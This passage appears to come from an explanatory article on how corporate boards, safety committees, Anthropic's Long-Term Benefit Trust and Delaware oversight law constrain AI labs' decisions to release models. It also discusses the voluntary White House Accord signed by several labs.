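The directors' other interests may also affect their judgment. Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sit on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major customer. A customer might want a new model quickly, though it would also suffer if the model misbehaved. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.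 OpenAI had not named one when the report came out, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

Not For Private Gain is not neutral, since it calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". But it credits OpenAI with complying on the power to halt releases, and most of its complaints are about information OpenAI could easily publish, such as the contract that defines the committee's approval rights.

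### With the chief executive in the room

There are good reasons for a chief executive to attend safety committee meetings. Directors considering a three-week delay need to know which customers it would affect and who could run the extra tests. The chief executive can tell them and then order the work that afternoon. A chief executive who has heard the evidence also can't claim later that they never received the warning, as several senior NASA officials did after *Challenger*. Staff also notice when a busy chief executive spends an afternoon on test results.

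However, a chief executive on the safety committee has usually approved the launch date and testing budget under review, and may own shares worth billions of dollars. Subordinates may also keep quiet. To disagree with Altman, the five employees on OpenAI's first committee would have had to contradict their boss in front of his fellow directors. In a similar position at Thiokol, Roger Boisjoly gave up arguing against the Challenger launch. Directors who hear only the chief executive's account also have no way to correct it, a problem Helen Toner described on OpenAI's earlier board.

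The committee can get most of the benefits if the chief executive attends without being a member. It can hear the chief executive's account, ask questions, and then meet the testers alone before it votes. The testers still won't be candid if they expect their boss to find out what they said and punish them. The committee could reduce that fear by requiring the company to get the chair's consent before dismissing anyone who has briefed the committee.

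### Anthropic's committee and trust

Neither of the Amodeis is on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the members were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters story on KSL. Narasimhan knows from the drug industry how to test a risky product before selling it. But neither man made his career in AI, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to interpret test results.

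Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating and corporate governance committee, which helps choose directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to provide independent oversight, can elect a majority of the board. The exemption allows Amodei, an executive, to help choose the people who oversee her.

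The trust has five members and holds a special class of stock with no financial value. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined. NPR says the trust appoints four of the seven directors, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports a condition on the fourth.

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
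|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other stockholders, among whom the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but the nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, according to HeadTopics, which could give them a lot of influence in a close dispute. For example, if the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model by two months and the three directors the founders chose did not, the seventh director would decide. The trust couldn't replace that director without the committee's consent.

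The trust also has no power to dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trust could only try to elect directors who would dismiss him.

The founders, in turn, can dissolve the trust, though NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. One founder who sided with the trust could therefore save it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralize it. Thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule it. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares quickly rallied behind their chief executive.

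There is a case for limiting trustees' powers. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard on the dangers of letting guardians of a company's mission override its investors. According to Fortune, which discusses Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, only three companies have tried this. One attempt failed spectacularly and another "melted down once" before Anthropic applied to sell shares. The designers of Anthropic's trust called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They gave a supermajority of stockholders a check on the trustees and made the required supermajority grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

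If nobody can remove a company's trustees, their bad judgment might wreck it, but giving the founders that power may keep trustees from standing up to them. Anthropic's arrangement protects safety decisions from outside investors much better than from the founders. That works well as long as the founders are cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay the release of Mythos for several months, when they felt they were ahead of their rivals. The trust's independence will matter most when the founders think they are falling behind.

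Thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Its trustees could be honest and independent but still fail to recognize an alarming test result.

### What directors owe under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's public benefit corporation are both subject to Delaware law, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious risks. The leading case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream and, if the allegations were true, the directors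 had made no real effort to monitor it.

In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors accepted management's assurances after the first crash. The court let their main claim proceed, and the parties later settled. Both rulings came before any trial, when the judges had to assume that the stockholders' allegations were true.

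Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, with a retired admiral as chair. More than four years later, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The committee may have prevented other failures, but it did not ensure that assembly workers followed basic procedures.

An AI lab's directors could hardly argue that dangerous models are a minor risk, especially after warning investors about them. But directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, so a board that sets up a committee and listens to its reports is fairly safe from liability even if it makes poor decisions. Stockholders also sue over harm to the company, not to the public. A board can easily set up a committee, and doing so reduces its legal risk, so the committee's existence is weak evidence that the directors care about safety.

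Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would prevent a lab from abolishing a committee it found inconvenient. To make much difference, the law would also have to give the committee the right to question staff and delay releases.

### Other labs and the White House Accord

Directors have less power to restrain a chief executive who controls the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked one of his launches could lose their seat at the next election. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which owns xAI. At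 Anthropic, exercising the founders' control requires a majority of seven people, so Dario Amodei would need to persuade at least three of the others.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to managers at its parent company, Alphabet. They can stop a release without a safety committee, but they also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are under pressure to launch. Alphabet's directors could provide a more independent check, though they also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing and may have little time for a single model's test results.

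Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI already had a safety committee, so the committee provision required little of it. New committees at Meta and xAI would be more credible if the companies' controlling shareholders, Zuckerberg and Musk, promised not to remove directors for delaying a model. Each could make that promise without waiting for rivals.
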